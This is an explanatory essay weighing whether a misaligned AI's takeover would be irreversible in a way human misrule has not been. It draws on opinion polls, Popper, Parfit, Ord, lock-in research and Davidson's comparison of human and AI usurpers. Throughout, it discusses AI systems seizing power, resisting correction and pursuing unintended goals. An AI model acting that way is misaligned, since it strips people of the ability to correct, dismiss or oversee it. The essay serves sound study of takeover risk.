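# Would a misaligned AI's rule be permanent where human misrule has not been?

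## The comparison with human misgovernment, and the objection that AI rule could not be undone

Some researchers who study advanced AI worry about takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. They worry mostly about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those that its makers, or the people it affects, intended. One response, called "the comparison" here, is that rule by AI could hardly be worse than rule by humans, since people have lived under tyrants, fought wars that killed tens of millions and watched states collapse.

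A common reply accepts the record of human misgovernment but argues that AI rule could last longer. Tyrants die, lose wars or lose the loyalty of their armies, and other people carry on after them. An AI that had taken over might hold power permanently, or might leave nobody alive to take it back. This report calls that reply the asymmetry. Whether it works depends on facts about politics and technology, and on which of several meanings one gives to "recovering from bad rule".

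### What supporters say, and what pollsters asked

A milder form of the comparison is that AI could hardly govern worse than politicians do. In 2021, a survey reported that half of Europeans would hand parliamentary seats to an algorithm. A contributor to the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with surviving technological risks, reposted the news as *More than half of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* and endorsed the idea. If the AI turned out corrupt or mistaken, the contributor wrote, "it will at least be correctable". This assumes that AI rule could be undone, which is what the argument for an asymmetry between AI and human misrule denies.

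Pollsters mostly explain such results as disappointment with human government. Oscar Jonsson, whose institute ran the 2021 survey, pointed to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy" (Sharecast, *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI*, 2021). Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters believe the current system is failing them. Neither claimed the public has much confidence in machines as such.

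Survey support for giving AI political power varies greatly with the wording of the question. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) found that a quarter of respondents preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving the freed seats to an AI with access to their data. The university's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported 51 percent support among Europeans but only 31 percent in Britain. NBC Washington reported that about 75 percent of Chinese respondents liked the idea and 60 percent of Americans opposed it. The two surveys' questions differ too much for the increase from 25 to 51 percent to show a trend.

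Later editions of the survey support the comparison less. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* asked people whether they would trust an app that knows their political opinions and suggests candidates to vote for them. Only 21.2 percent said yes, though the figure was 34.8 percent among those aged 18 to 24. *European Tech Insights 2025*, a survey of 3,010 adults in ten European countries, asked about the workplace rather than parliament, but its result is relevant because the question assumed that the AI would perform better. Even so, 90.3 percent preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to an AI boss who makes none.

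In November 2025 the polling firm Rasmussen Reports (2025), working with the Heartland Institute, asked likely US voters aged 18 to 39 about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. 41 percent supported it, 49 percent opposed it, and 10 percent were unsure. The question first reminded respondents that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, which probably raised support. In the same poll, according to *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 35 percent would let an AI control all of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war, and 56 percent would not.

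The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public input into AI, has asked more often than anyone here and in more countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), which draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Trust is one thing and a judgment about decisions is another. When the project asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than elected representatives, 38 percent agreed in the round described in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, and 36.6 percent in the project's ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries. (The project's own annual review, *Democracy and AI*, attaches the 58 percent to a question about decisions, which does not fit those other results.)

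That ninth round also shows that people can view AI favourably without wanting to be ruled by it. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to decide community matters for them, and only 8.4 percent wanted to delegate to another human, while 49.7 percent wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and two thirds were under 35, and the Collective Intelligence Project itself warns against treating them as a representative sample.

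None of these answers amounts to accepting a takeover. A parliament that gives a seat to an algorithm can probably take it back, and respondents presumably pictured an arrangement of that kind. The closest result is in the project's annual review, where a large minority, 28 percent, agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. But "better" in the question most naturally means better by the respondent's own standards, which a misaligned AI cannot be counted on to share.

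### The two arguments, premise by premise

The comparison runs as follows.

1. Human beings have governed one another very badly, with tyranny, war and state failure throughout the record.
2. Rule by AI, even misaligned AI, would be no worse than that.
3. A prospect no worse than what people have already lived through is no reason for alarm.
4. So the prospect of rule by AI is no reason for alarm.

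The argument has a problem even if we set permanence aside. If "that" in premise 2 refers to the worst of the record, premise 3 looks false, since a return of Stalinism would be no worse than Stalinism and would still be alarming. If it refers to ordinary, mediocre government, premise 3 is more plausible but premise 2 is much harder to defend. A supporter of the comparison has to use the same reading in both premises.

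The asymmetry leaves premise 3 alone and goes after premise 2.

1. Human misrule ends: people overthrow it, reform it or outlast it.
2. A misaligned AI's rule would not end, because its goals are locked in or because people are extinct.
3. A harm that nobody can undo is worse than an equal harm that somebody can.
4. So a misaligned AI's rule would be worse than human misrule of equal severity.
5. So premise 2 of the comparison is false, and the comparison fails.

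The argument is weak between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 covers only harms of equal severity, and a misaligned AI's rule need not be as harsh as Stalin's. An AI with goals nobody intended could rule negligently or mildly. To reach step 5 in that case, one has to know how much weight permanence deserves, to show that a lesser but lasting harm can outweigh a greater but temporary one. Premise 2 also uses the word "would", but many people who find the asymmetry persuasive could defend only "might well". The argument would then need a probability too.

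Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because particular tyrannies have repeatedly ended but tyranny itself has not. A critic could fairly ask why the asymmetry rests on comparing single human regimes with AI rule as a whole.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. He separates this from two related cases, one in which a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves and one in which AI gradually makes the world too complex for people to understand or steer. He then asks what people would lose in a takeover and distinguishes three kinds of loss.

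*Domination* is illegitimate power over people. Not all power over someone disempowers them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, company and some purpose. *Disenfranchisement* happens at the level of the species, when AI systems, rather than humans, come to play the key role in deciding how civilisation develops.

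Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can each occur without the other. Well-fed people with friends and hobbies could have no influence on their civilisation's future, which would leave them disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The reverse has happened many times under human rule. A dictator who starves a province incapacitates its inhabitants, but on Bales's definition humanity keeps its franchise because a human is still in control, even though this does little for the inhabitants. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society to AI is a different case from a democracy losing it, and he leaves open whether some forms of disempowerment might even be desirable.

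In the debate about the asymmetry, disempowerment usually means something close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement: people survive but can no longer decide how the world is run. Extinction means that nobody survives. Bales points out that the two are connected. Extinction ends all human influence, and disempowerment removes a safeguard against extinction, since many big decisions are now made by people who want humanity to continue. The distinction still matters a great deal for the asymmetry, because the permanence of extinction needs no further argument, while the claim that disempowerment would be permanent needs an explanation of why the arrangement would last.

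Bales does not think the case is proven. He argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI and that the grounds for expecting such power are speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

### Two definitions of lock-in

The usual explanation is lock-in. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses the word for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote that definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) but use a different one. They say a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability.

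The uncertainty they mean is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, but who still treats things like the weather as random. A coup that surprises everyone alive might not surprise this observer, in which case the uncertainty was gone before the coup happened.

Finnveden and colleagues object to Ord's version because "impossible to change" depends on who might make the change and what options they have, which is often hard to settle, particularly for an entity built to dislike certain changes. Suppose an AI ruler could hand power back to people in an afternoon but will never want to. Change is then almost impossible for the people, though in a sense easy for the AI. The second definition avoids this problem because it considers only how likely the handover is. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is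 that their definition does not distinguish a society that rashly made its first guess permanent from one that thought for a very long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

Lock-in is not bad by definition, and the same authors suggest that people might want to make some basic human rights last. They define global value lock-in as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before. It can eventually end, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. A defender of the asymmetry could likewise weaken the premise's "never" to "not for millions of years". Their main claim is about what advanced AI would make feasible, and their central case is an institution whose AI systems faithfully pursue its values. They do say that failure to solve alignment could lead to permanent human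 disempowerment, but showing that a misaligned AI's rule would be stable requires a separate argument.

### Recovery: in what sense, and for whom

"Recovery" can mean that the bad rule ends, that something better replaces it, or that what was lost is restored. In each of these senses, one party can recover while another does not, and the parties that matter include at least the individual victim, a people, and the human species.

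Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which *AGI and Lock-in* includes in a list of unstable states, lasted 12 years and fell because Germany lost the war. Nazi rule ended in 1945 for every German still alive. West Germans had a working democracy from 1949, but East Germans exchanged one dictatorship for another and had to wait until 1990. The human population went on growing, but there was no recovery for the roughly six million Jews the regime murdered, and the Yiddish-speaking communities of Poland and Lithuania did not come back as they had been.

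Humanity recovered from the Third Reich in the sense that the species survived and the regime ended, but the victims were never restored, and murder is as permanent when a human government commits it as when an AI does. The asymmetry between human and AI misrule is therefore strongest when recovery means that the species outlasts the regime. It loses most of its force when recovery means restoring the victims, because human misrule has also done many things that nobody can undo. Disempowerment by AI could even reverse the pattern, with individual people living tolerably well while the species never regains a say in its future.

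There are three views of this asymmetry. The first is that permanence decides the matter, because a catastrophe that can never be repaired is in a different class from one that can. The second is that permanence favours neither side, because human rule could become irreversible too. The third is that an AI's rule would also end, as other rule has. People who hold these views disagree about what was restored when human tyrannies ended, whether the causes that brought those tyrannies down would work against an AI, and whether people could survive a takeover and regain control. They also disagree about whether human rulers could become impossible to remove, and how much a difference in permanence matters when the harms being compared are not equally severe.

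## The view that permanence decides the matter

Two arguments lead to this view, and a reader can accept either without the other. The political argument is about whether people now alive can get rid of whoever rules them. The argument from the future is about everything people might still do or become, and it would apply even if nobody ruled anybody.

### Rulers whom the ruled can dismiss

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) objected to the question "Who should rule?", which he traced back to Plato. Anyone who asks it will answer "the best" or "the wisest", because nobody advocates rule by the worst. But even people who give that answer admit that rulers are not reliably good or wise. Popper asked instead how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist, he narrowed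 this to the more practical question of how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

Comparing AI rule with human misrule is a way to answer Plato's question of who should rule, since it is about which of the two would govern better. A follower of Popper would first ask whether people could dismiss an AI ruler.

He accordingly called a government a democracy if the ruled can remove it peacefully, for example by voting. He called it a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which he thought meant "in most cases, not at all". He did not care about the labels, and in Der Spiegel (1987) he remarked that Britain and Denmark are monarchies and also very good democracies, while the German Democratic Republic was not a democracy. On this test, an AI with a seat in parliament would be acceptable if voters could take the seat back at the next election, but an AI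 that no one could remove would be unacceptable even if its policies were excellent. The Lifeboat Foundation contributor who called AI lawmakers "correctable" was in effect applying the same test.

An objection to an irremovable AI, even one with excellent policies, can be drawn from Popper. He held that accepting even a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people can work for peaceful change, is better than submitting to a tyranny "however wise or benevolent". He had several reasons, and some apply to AI better than others.

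One is prudence. He thought that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it was madness to base politics on the faint hope of getting excellent ones. This worry still applies to an AI's goals, even though an advocate of AI rule could argue that the AI might be far above average intellectually. People would have to decide that its goals were good before handing over power, and if they later discovered they were wrong, they could do nothing about it.

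Another reason comes from Popper, who wrote that a dictator, "even if he were benevolent", would rob everyone else of their responsibility, and so of their human rights and duties. This applies as much to a machine as to a human ruler. Popper's concern is close to what Bales calls domination. It will not persuade someone who thinks that only well-being matters, and such a person may reasonably prefer a kind and competent AI to a bad parliament.

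Permanence also matters because it can prevent errors from being corrected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's defence of democracy to his view of science, in which knowledge grows because people are free to criticise it. A ruler who cannot lose office can ignore criticism. An AI might well be better than any parliament at correcting its own factual mistakes, since they would get in the way of its plans. But it would have no motive to fix a mistake in its goals, because it would judge them by those same goals and find nothing wrong, and the people who could see the problem would have no power to fix it.

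The argument holds even if people consent to the AI's rule. Plato raised the case of a free people that chooses a tyrant, and Popper noted that this had happened a number of times. Democrats who base democracy only on the majority's right to rule must then both resist the tyrant and accept him. Popper avoided this contradiction by basing democracy on avoiding tyranny instead. He concluded in 1988 that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. If the 41 percent of young American voters who told Rasmussen Reports that they would let an AI control most public policy grew into a majority, their vote would, on Popper's view, settle the matter only if a later vote could reverse it.

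A ruler can be a tyrant in Popper's sense without ruling permanently. Spaniards could not vote Francisco Franco out, so he was a tyrant in this sense throughout his rule, which ended when he died in 1975. Popper's view supports the asymmetry between human and AI misrule only if one adds that people who cannot remove a ruler depend on something else to do it, such as old age, a lost war or a quarrel inside the palace, and that these might also fail to remove an AI.

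Popper argued that no political power has ever been unchecked, because even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police, his henchmen and his hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. But he said this holds only so long as one man cannot accumulate enough physical power to dominate all the others. An AI that ran its own police and weapons would not need human helpers, so Popper's argument would not apply to it. Whether any AI could get into that position is a separate question.

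### Mistakes that a country survives

A century earlier, Tocqueville had made a similar argument from observation in *Democracy In America*. He did not think Americans were well governed. He thought their laws were often defective or incomplete and changed too frequently, and their officials were often less able and less honest than the men an aristocracy would have put in office. Aristocracies, he wrote, are "infinitely more expert in the science of legislation". He thought the American republics prospered anyway partly because Americans could repair their mistakes.

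He explained that a bad magistrate holds power for a short time, has no lasting interest in common with the next bad magistrate, and faces rivals who have every reason to expose him. Aristocrats, however, share a class interest that outlives each of them, so their errors all tend in the same direction and pass to their descendants.

This shows how a governor that makes more mistakes can still be the better choice. Suppose a parliament makes one serious mistake a year and takes five years to repeal each one, so about five are in force at any time. Suppose also that an AI makes only one every ten years, but nobody can repeal its mistakes. After fifty years the AI also has five mistakes in force, after a century it has ten, and the number keeps rising. The example assumes that the AI never reverses a mistake on its own, which is reasonable for errors that follow from its goals but not for errors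 of fact.

Tocqueville's praise applied only to a community that can put up with bad laws for a while and wait, "without destruction", for its legislation as a whole to improve. Elsewhere in the book he warned that democracies learn only from experience, and that many nations may perish while they wait to see what their errors lead to. *Repairable Mistakes*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, adds a second condition, that mistakes stay repairable only while the means of repairing them are intact. Human extinction would violate the first condition, and disempowerment would violate the second, because people would survive, perhaps knowing exactly what had gone wrong, but would have no institution through which to change it.

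The America Tocqueville described was less able to repair its mistakes than his praise suggests. It took a civil war to end slavery, and almost directly after calling repairable faults the great privilege of the Americans, he recalled crossing land whose Indian nations were already extinct. The citizens who made the mistakes had much more of this privilege than the people those mistakes harmed.

### Three outcomes, and the gap between the last two

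The political argument hardly applies to extinction, which leaves nobody to be ruled, but the argument from the future starts with it. On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is obviously worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He says most people believe it is the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believes the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

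His reason is that so much time is left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. A war that killed 99 percent of today's population would leave about 80 million people. If they and their descendants could rebuild, most of that history would still be ahead of them.

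On this scale, the worst wars on record are close to peace. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive. Comparing AI with human misrule means judging it by what humanity has already lived through, which cannot include extinction.

Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction prevents nearly all possible happiness. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, but care about what Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and moral progress), would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds would probably come in future centuries. Either way, the argument depends on caring whether future people exist. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody will see much less in the second gap, only the deaths of the last 1 percent and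 the loss of whatever they had hoped to leave behind.

Estimates of how bad human extinction would be show how much people care about permanence. Matthew Rendall, who works on the ethics of future generations, reports that Richard Posner in 2004 put the cost of extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. That is less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time, so it assigns very little value to a billion years of future generations. Rendall also quotes an estimate that a war that kills everyone would be something like a million times worse than one that kills 99 percent.

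### From extinction to lost potential

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord extended this idea to catastrophes that leave survivors. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted a risk as existential if it threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. He drew from this a rule of thumb called Maxipok. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) summarises it as the principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus for improving humanity's long-term prospects.

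In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form it cannot escape. He sorts such dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody does, but the structure of society prevents people from coordinating to change it. In the second, a small group wants the dystopia and forces it on everyone else. In the third, most people want it but are mistaken, because they have settled for far less than they could have had.

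The dystopia that people want is the kind most relevant to a mild AI ruler. Its subjects might be comfortable and even content, but on Ord's account its rule could still be an existential catastrophe, because the standard is what humanity could have achieved. On this view, a gentle tyranny that never ends may be worse than a cruel one that ends after thirty years, because the cruel one leaves most of humanity's potential intact, though not that of its victims, while the gentle one may destroy nearly all of it.

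Cold War writers argued over a similar pair of outcomes when they debated whether it would be better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) objects that no policy decision was ever a simple choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. Anyone who preferred to be red could also hope that Soviet rule would end, as it did five years after that paper. Without that hope, the two outcomes would be much closer to equally bad, at least for someone who judges them by how much potential is lost.

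A supporter of the comparison can reasonably doubt that humanity's potential is so great. If people have governed as badly as the record suggests, it is not obvious that they would use another billion years well. Parfit offers more hope than evidence. He argues that non-religious ethics is so young that nobody can predict how it will develop, so high hopes are "not irrational". MacAskill and Assadi dispute Maxipok on related grounds, saying it assumes that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures fall in between, keeping humans alive and in charge guarantees much less than the principle suggests, so less is lost if they lose control.

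William MacAskill raises a more specific problem in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 percent. If each chance is one half, there is a one in four chance that the region stays empty. So if the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it first seems, the figure MacAskill gives as an example.

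An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own. Parfit's argument shows that some civilisation is much better than none, so anyone who uses it to condemn a takeover must also judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers think it would be, but that judgment needs its own defence. A utilitarian who expected the AI to fill the galaxy with happy minds might even count the takeover as a gain. People in Parfit's other group could accept that an AI might do magnificent science and still deny that a world in which humans have no say is progress towards a just one.

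So the argument from the future is strongest against extinction followed by nothing of value, and against an AI that would build nothing worth having. It is weaker against a misaligned AI whose civilisation would be strange and partly good. The political argument is more useful in that case because it does not require estimating what the AI's civilisation would be worth.

### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers of AI much more intelligent than people will not be able to learn from failure the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Developers can test and correct systems that are too weak to take over, but their methods then have to work on a system strong enough to do so, under conditions that the earlier tests could not reproduce. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky and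 Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair after launch.

This turns Tocqueville's condition into a prediction that the community will not survive its mistake. That prediction depends on the contestable assumptions that failure would come suddenly at some threshold and that it would be total. If AI systems fail in steps, with early failures that are serious but survivable, people would get several attempts and could learn from each. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that surviving the failures of weak systems is little evidence about strong ones, because the weak ones lacked the ability to defeat correction. This is a fair point about what such experience can prove, but it does not show that the experience would be worthless.

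The last chance to correct a mistake might also pass before anything looks permanent. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for only ten years but uses them to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". No single step is irrevocable, and an observer in year five would see a regime with five years left. His example has human leaders, but the same reasoning applies to an AI.

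Several recent writers have concluded that keeping mistakes correctable should take priority over trying to get everything right. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that any major new law or institution should expire unless renewed, for instance after twenty years or a set amount of computation. He thinks this especially suits questions that people do not yet have the wisdom to settle, such as what rights to give AIs and how to use resources in space. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". He also gives Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, as an example of a temporary arrangement that worked. Its founding countries set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years,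 and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

MacAskill has since named this aim "viatopia", meaning a society that is on track to a near-best future without having decided what that future is. In an essay published by Forethought, he compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (February 2026), he warned that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet. That also applies to well-meant plans, such as giving lasting power to an AI that everyone believes is aligned.

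Anthropic adopted similar reasoning in the constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining human oversight over its own broader ethical judgment during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect. A model could have mistaken values without knowing it, so people need to be able to notice and correct them. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable. The constitution shows that the concern has spread well beyond philosophers, although it is not evidence that Claude will do what Anthropic asks.

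### Everything is irreversible in some sense

A critic can object that irreversibility is too common to decide anything. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, discusses this difficulty in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Because time runs in one direction, any loss is in a sense irreversible, even a wasted afternoon. Permanence in that sense could not distinguish an AI takeover from a trivial loss.

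Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of "irreversible". A step can be irreversible because it removes flexibility that would be valuable once people know more, so it is worth sacrificing something now to keep the choice open. He thinks this meaning fits climate change best. A harm can also be irreversible because what people lose is different in kind from anything they could get in exchange, which he thinks fits the extinction of species.

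Both meanings apply to AI takeover. Handing over or losing control gives up flexibility when people know very little about what the AI would do with power, and human extinction destroys something that has no substitute. So the view survives the objection, but its proponents have to specify which meaning they rely on. The second meaning also applies to human misrule, since the people and languages that human governments have destroyed had no substitute either. AI takeover adds the loss of flexibility for the whole species.

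Irreversible losses can also follow from either choice, as Sunstein has stressed in his work on precaution. If people delayed advanced AI for thirty years and it would have cured diseases in that time, the deaths it would have prevented would be permanent. Someone who thinks that permanence decides the matter must therefore count the permanent harms of delay as well as those of going ahead. The usual answer is that although some people would die because of a delay, everyone else would still be free to reconsider, and a takeover would take that freedom from everyone.

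### The same argument condemns irremovable people

The other objection is that none of this is specific to AI. Stalin and the Kim family in North Korea fail Popper's test as completely as any machine would. A supporter of the comparison could even welcome the test, because most governments in history have been tyrannies by Popper's definition, which makes the human record look worse.

The best reply is to concede this. The political argument supports the asymmetry's third premise, that a harm nobody can undo is worse than an equal harm somebody can, but not the second, that a misaligned AI's rule would not end. Popper's remark about hangmen suggests why an AI might be harder to remove than a human tyrant, but that is a claim about how power works, and it could be false.

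The argument from the future also applies to more than AI takeover. MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be. He attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as which country leads when advanced AI arrives. He sees no strong reason for someone who is confident that an AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one to refuse to take a view on whether lasting American or lasting Chinese dominance would be worse.

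A consistent holder of this view would therefore oppose a permanent human dictatorship for the same reasons as a permanent AI one, as MacAskill does. His proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* begin with preventing autocracy after the arrival of AI that can do most human work, and he wants to stop any single country, even a democracy, from dominating the world at that point. He worries that a democracy could turn autocratic once its rulers no longer need other people to work or fight for them.

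## The view that permanence favours neither side

A person can agree that mistakes should stay repairable and still deny that this counts against AI in particular. On this view, permanence would make bad AI rule much worse but would be one of the attractions of good AI rule, so knowing that the rule would last does not tell anyone which kind it would be. Anyone who cites permanence as a reason to fear AI rule has already assumed that the rule would be bad, which a supporter of the comparison disputes.

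*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, gives this view some support. The technology it describes could preserve a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for one religion, or whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. Finnveden and colleagues count the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe, but add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. They find it plausible that a good institution would resist all sources of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection.

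Basic rights are a favourable example, though, because a permanent right to dismiss the government keeps everything else open to change. A person could consistently want that right to be permanent and reject a permanent ruler, who would prevent such change.

### Better than what?

The multiplier also needs a baseline. Let an AI's rule be worth *a* per year, and let the human government that people would otherwise have had be worth *h* per year. After *T* years, the AI's rule has made the world better or worse by (*a* − *h*) × *T*. Permanence makes *T* very large but does not change the sign, which depends on whether *a* is greater than *h*. A tolerable AI that does slightly worse than people would have done therefore causes a very large loss in the end, which is how Ord can call a comfortable dystopia a catastrophe.

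The formula uses fixed values for *a* and *h*, but both may change over time. Suppose the AI's rule is always worth 5 per century, while human government starts at 3 per century and steadily improves by 1 each century. Human government would reach the AI's rate after two centuries, and its total value would equal the AI's after four. From then on, AI rule would leave the world worse off overall. If human government stagnated or declined, the AI would stay ahead. A long duration therefore favours whichever ruler is better at improving, and an AI whose goals never change can improve only at pursuing those goals.

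### An AI usurper and a human one

The multiplier view makes the ruler's character decisive. Davidson (2025) compares the characters of human and AI rulers in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note published by Forethought. Davidson asks whether it would be worse for one person or a small group to take over the world using AI than for AI to take over for itself. If either could hold power indefinitely, permanence does not help decide which is worse.

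Davidson first compares what shaped human and AI minds. Evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still profit from much selfish behaviour during their lives. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward. A chatbot first learns from a mass of human text, including selfish examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains it towards answers that people rate highly. Developers can also monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson finds today's AIs humble, cooperative and kind, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

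In the first version of this argument, in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025), he wrote that developers reward AIs only for "being nice and helpful". In the May 2025 revision, he changed "being" to "appearing". The new wording is more accurate, because raters see only what a model does. It is also a large concession, because an AI with quite different aims could earn the same reward.

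However, the relevant comparison is between an AI that seized power and a person who did, not between a random AI and a random person. Davidson first treats this as a statistical problem. People know roughly how much human values vary and far less about what AIs will value, so the range of possibilities is wider for AI. If only agents with bad enough values seize power, this wider range can make the AIs that do so worse on average than the humans who do, even if the average AI is better than the average human. Suppose values follow a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If every agent below −1 seizes power, the AIs that do so average about −2.8 and the humans about −1.5.

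Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then partly withdraws it. He argues that seizing power depends mostly on whether an agent respects law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term aims. In an AI, the trait that matters is corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A takeover would be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but weaker evidence that training for good values had, because corrigibility may be hard to instil for separate reasons. Davidson also doubts that AIs will care about anything truly alien, since he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AIs learn. Even so, he thinks a takeover should make people more worried about the AI's values.

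The same reasoning counts against the human usurper. People vary greatly in how moral they are, and Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Such a ruler might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with alien values would have no reason to do. But Davidson concedes that a secure ruler living in abundance has less to gain from mistreating anyone, so a human tyrant might behave better once in power.

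He also gives great weight to competence. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart, so he expects it to avoid disastrous blunders that a human might make, for instance in handling threats. He acknowledges that a human who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well. Competence, like permanence, also magnifies the effects of a ruler's aims, whether good or bad. It helps the ruled only if those aims are compatible with their interests, and people may find it easier to survive an incompetent tyrant than an efficient one.

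Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. That conclusion depends on developers continuing to train AIs much as they trained the chatbots of early 2025, and he doubts they will. Because internet text is running out, he expects far more training on games, software projects and research tasks, with success scored automatically. This could instil drives such as making progress minute by minute, or avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI that ruled by those drives might use the future in ways that are almost worthless to people. Davidson expects developers to continue some training in kindness, with more for AIs that work in counselling than for those in logistics. He guesses that such AIs would waste large parts of the future but still create much that people would value. As a partial remedy, he suggests training software agents in a simulated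 company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the agents treat them.

Even if Davidson is right, he has only compared an AI and a person who have each seized the world. Very little human misgovernment is like that. A corrupt parliament or a failed state governs one country badly, while other countries carry on and its own people may yet replace it. Using the essay to compare AI rule with human misrule in general would require assuming that ordinary human government is about as bad as a self-obsessed dictator ruling the world, which Davidson does not claim.

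### What readers objected

In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought the essay's arguments suggested that human takeover would be better in expectation. Another wanted a broader comparison and was not confident that even the US government would do good if AI gave it control of the world. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right only if alignment turns out to be easy. He expected alignment to become harder as developers rewarded models more for outcomes, as OpenAI had done with o1.

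One critic disputed the claim that AIs will not care about alien things, arguing that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. In one well-known case, a system meant to recognise tumours in medical photographs learned to recognise the rulers next to them. Another reader replied that this goal was unintended but not alien, since a ruler is a human concept. The critic accepted the point, but still suspected that the goals of more complex systems would be harder for people to understand. The distinction may matter little to someone living under the AI, since a goal can be easy to understand and still be terrible.

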